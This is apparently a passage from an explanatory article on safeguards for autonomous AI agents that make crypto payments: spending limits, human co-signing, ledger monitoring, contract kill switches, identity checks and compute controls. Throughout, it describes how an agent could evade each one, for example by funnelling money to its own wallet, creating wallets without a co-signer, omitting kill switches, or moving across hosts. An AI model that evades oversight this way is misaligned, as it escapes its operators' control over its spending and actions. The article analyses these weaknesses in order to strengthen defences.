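Most agents that make payments already have preset spending limits, according to Wu. Allen and colleagues suggest adding circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual.

A spending limit on one wallet doesn't apply to money that has moved to another. Suppose a smart account lets an agent spend $50 a day. The agent could send $50 a day to an address of its own and have $1,500 there after 30 days, to spend without a limit. A list of approved recipients would block those transfers, but customers could still pay the new address directly.

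#### Human co-signing

If a wallet requires signatures from both the agent and a person, the person can veto any payment from it. The agent can't remove that requirement, but it can create another wallet that doesn't need the person's signature.

Marino and Juels suggest a version that could reach such wallets. Companies that can freeze funds, such as stablecoin issuers, could require proof that a human approved any unusual payment, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a mobile app. If an issuer built this requirement into the token's contract, the requirement would apply to every address that held the token, whoever generated the key.

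This safeguard would also apply to people. Marino and Juels want to restrict safeguards to agents so that other blockchain users will accept them, but by their own argument about anonymity, nobody can reliably tell which users are agents.

#### Monitoring the blockchain

Monitoring does cover keys that an agent generates, because the ledger records every payment. Marino and Juels propose looking for patterns typical of agents and adapting existing fraud-detection systems.

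False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose one address in 1,000 belongs to an agent, and a detector catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of other addresses. Among a million addresses, it would correctly flag 900 agents and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. The real proportion of agents is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of alarms would be right in practice.

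Even an accurate alarm stops a payment only if an issuer or exchange acts on it, and neither can do anything about ether that stays in the agent's own wallet.

#### Switches for stopping contracts

Researchers have designed kill switches for smart contracts, as well as tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a time. Marino and Juels recommend more work on both. These would help when an agent publishes a faulty contract by mistake, if its developer made it use a template with a switch. An agent that writes its own contract can leave the switch out.

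#### Identifying the person behind the agent

*Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) proposes that anyone deploying an agent pass an identity check first, and that the company running the platform watch for money laundering. Gong proposes that firms record who owns each agent, which wallets it can use, how much it may transfer and how to withdraw its authority.

Both proposals assume a platform or firm with power over the agent's payments. An agent that holds its own key and rents an ordinary server has no such platform or firm. The nearest equivalent is the hosting company, which is paid for the server but doesn't handle the agent's other payments.

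*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. A "thin" identity connects an agent to a person whom a court can hold responsible. A "thick" identity would let a court hold the agent itself liable when no person was in a good position to prevent the harm.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that a court could order the seizure of an agent's funds, while anyone who had materially helped to deploy the agent, or had benefited from its deployment, would still be liable, so that developers couldn't use it as a shield. A seizure order would work against stablecoins, through the issuer, but not against ether.

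#### Controls on computing

If computing is the tighter limit, safeguards on computing should be more effective than safeguards on wallets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes three that don't depend on who generated the agent's key: watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated sign-ups harder, and requiring customers to prove they are human in sensitive cases.

The paper argues that such controls can make self-supporting agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread itself over several hosts and countries. Making them rarer would still be worthwhile. An agent that keeps losing its server has to get past these controls every time it moves, but it only has to create a wallet once.
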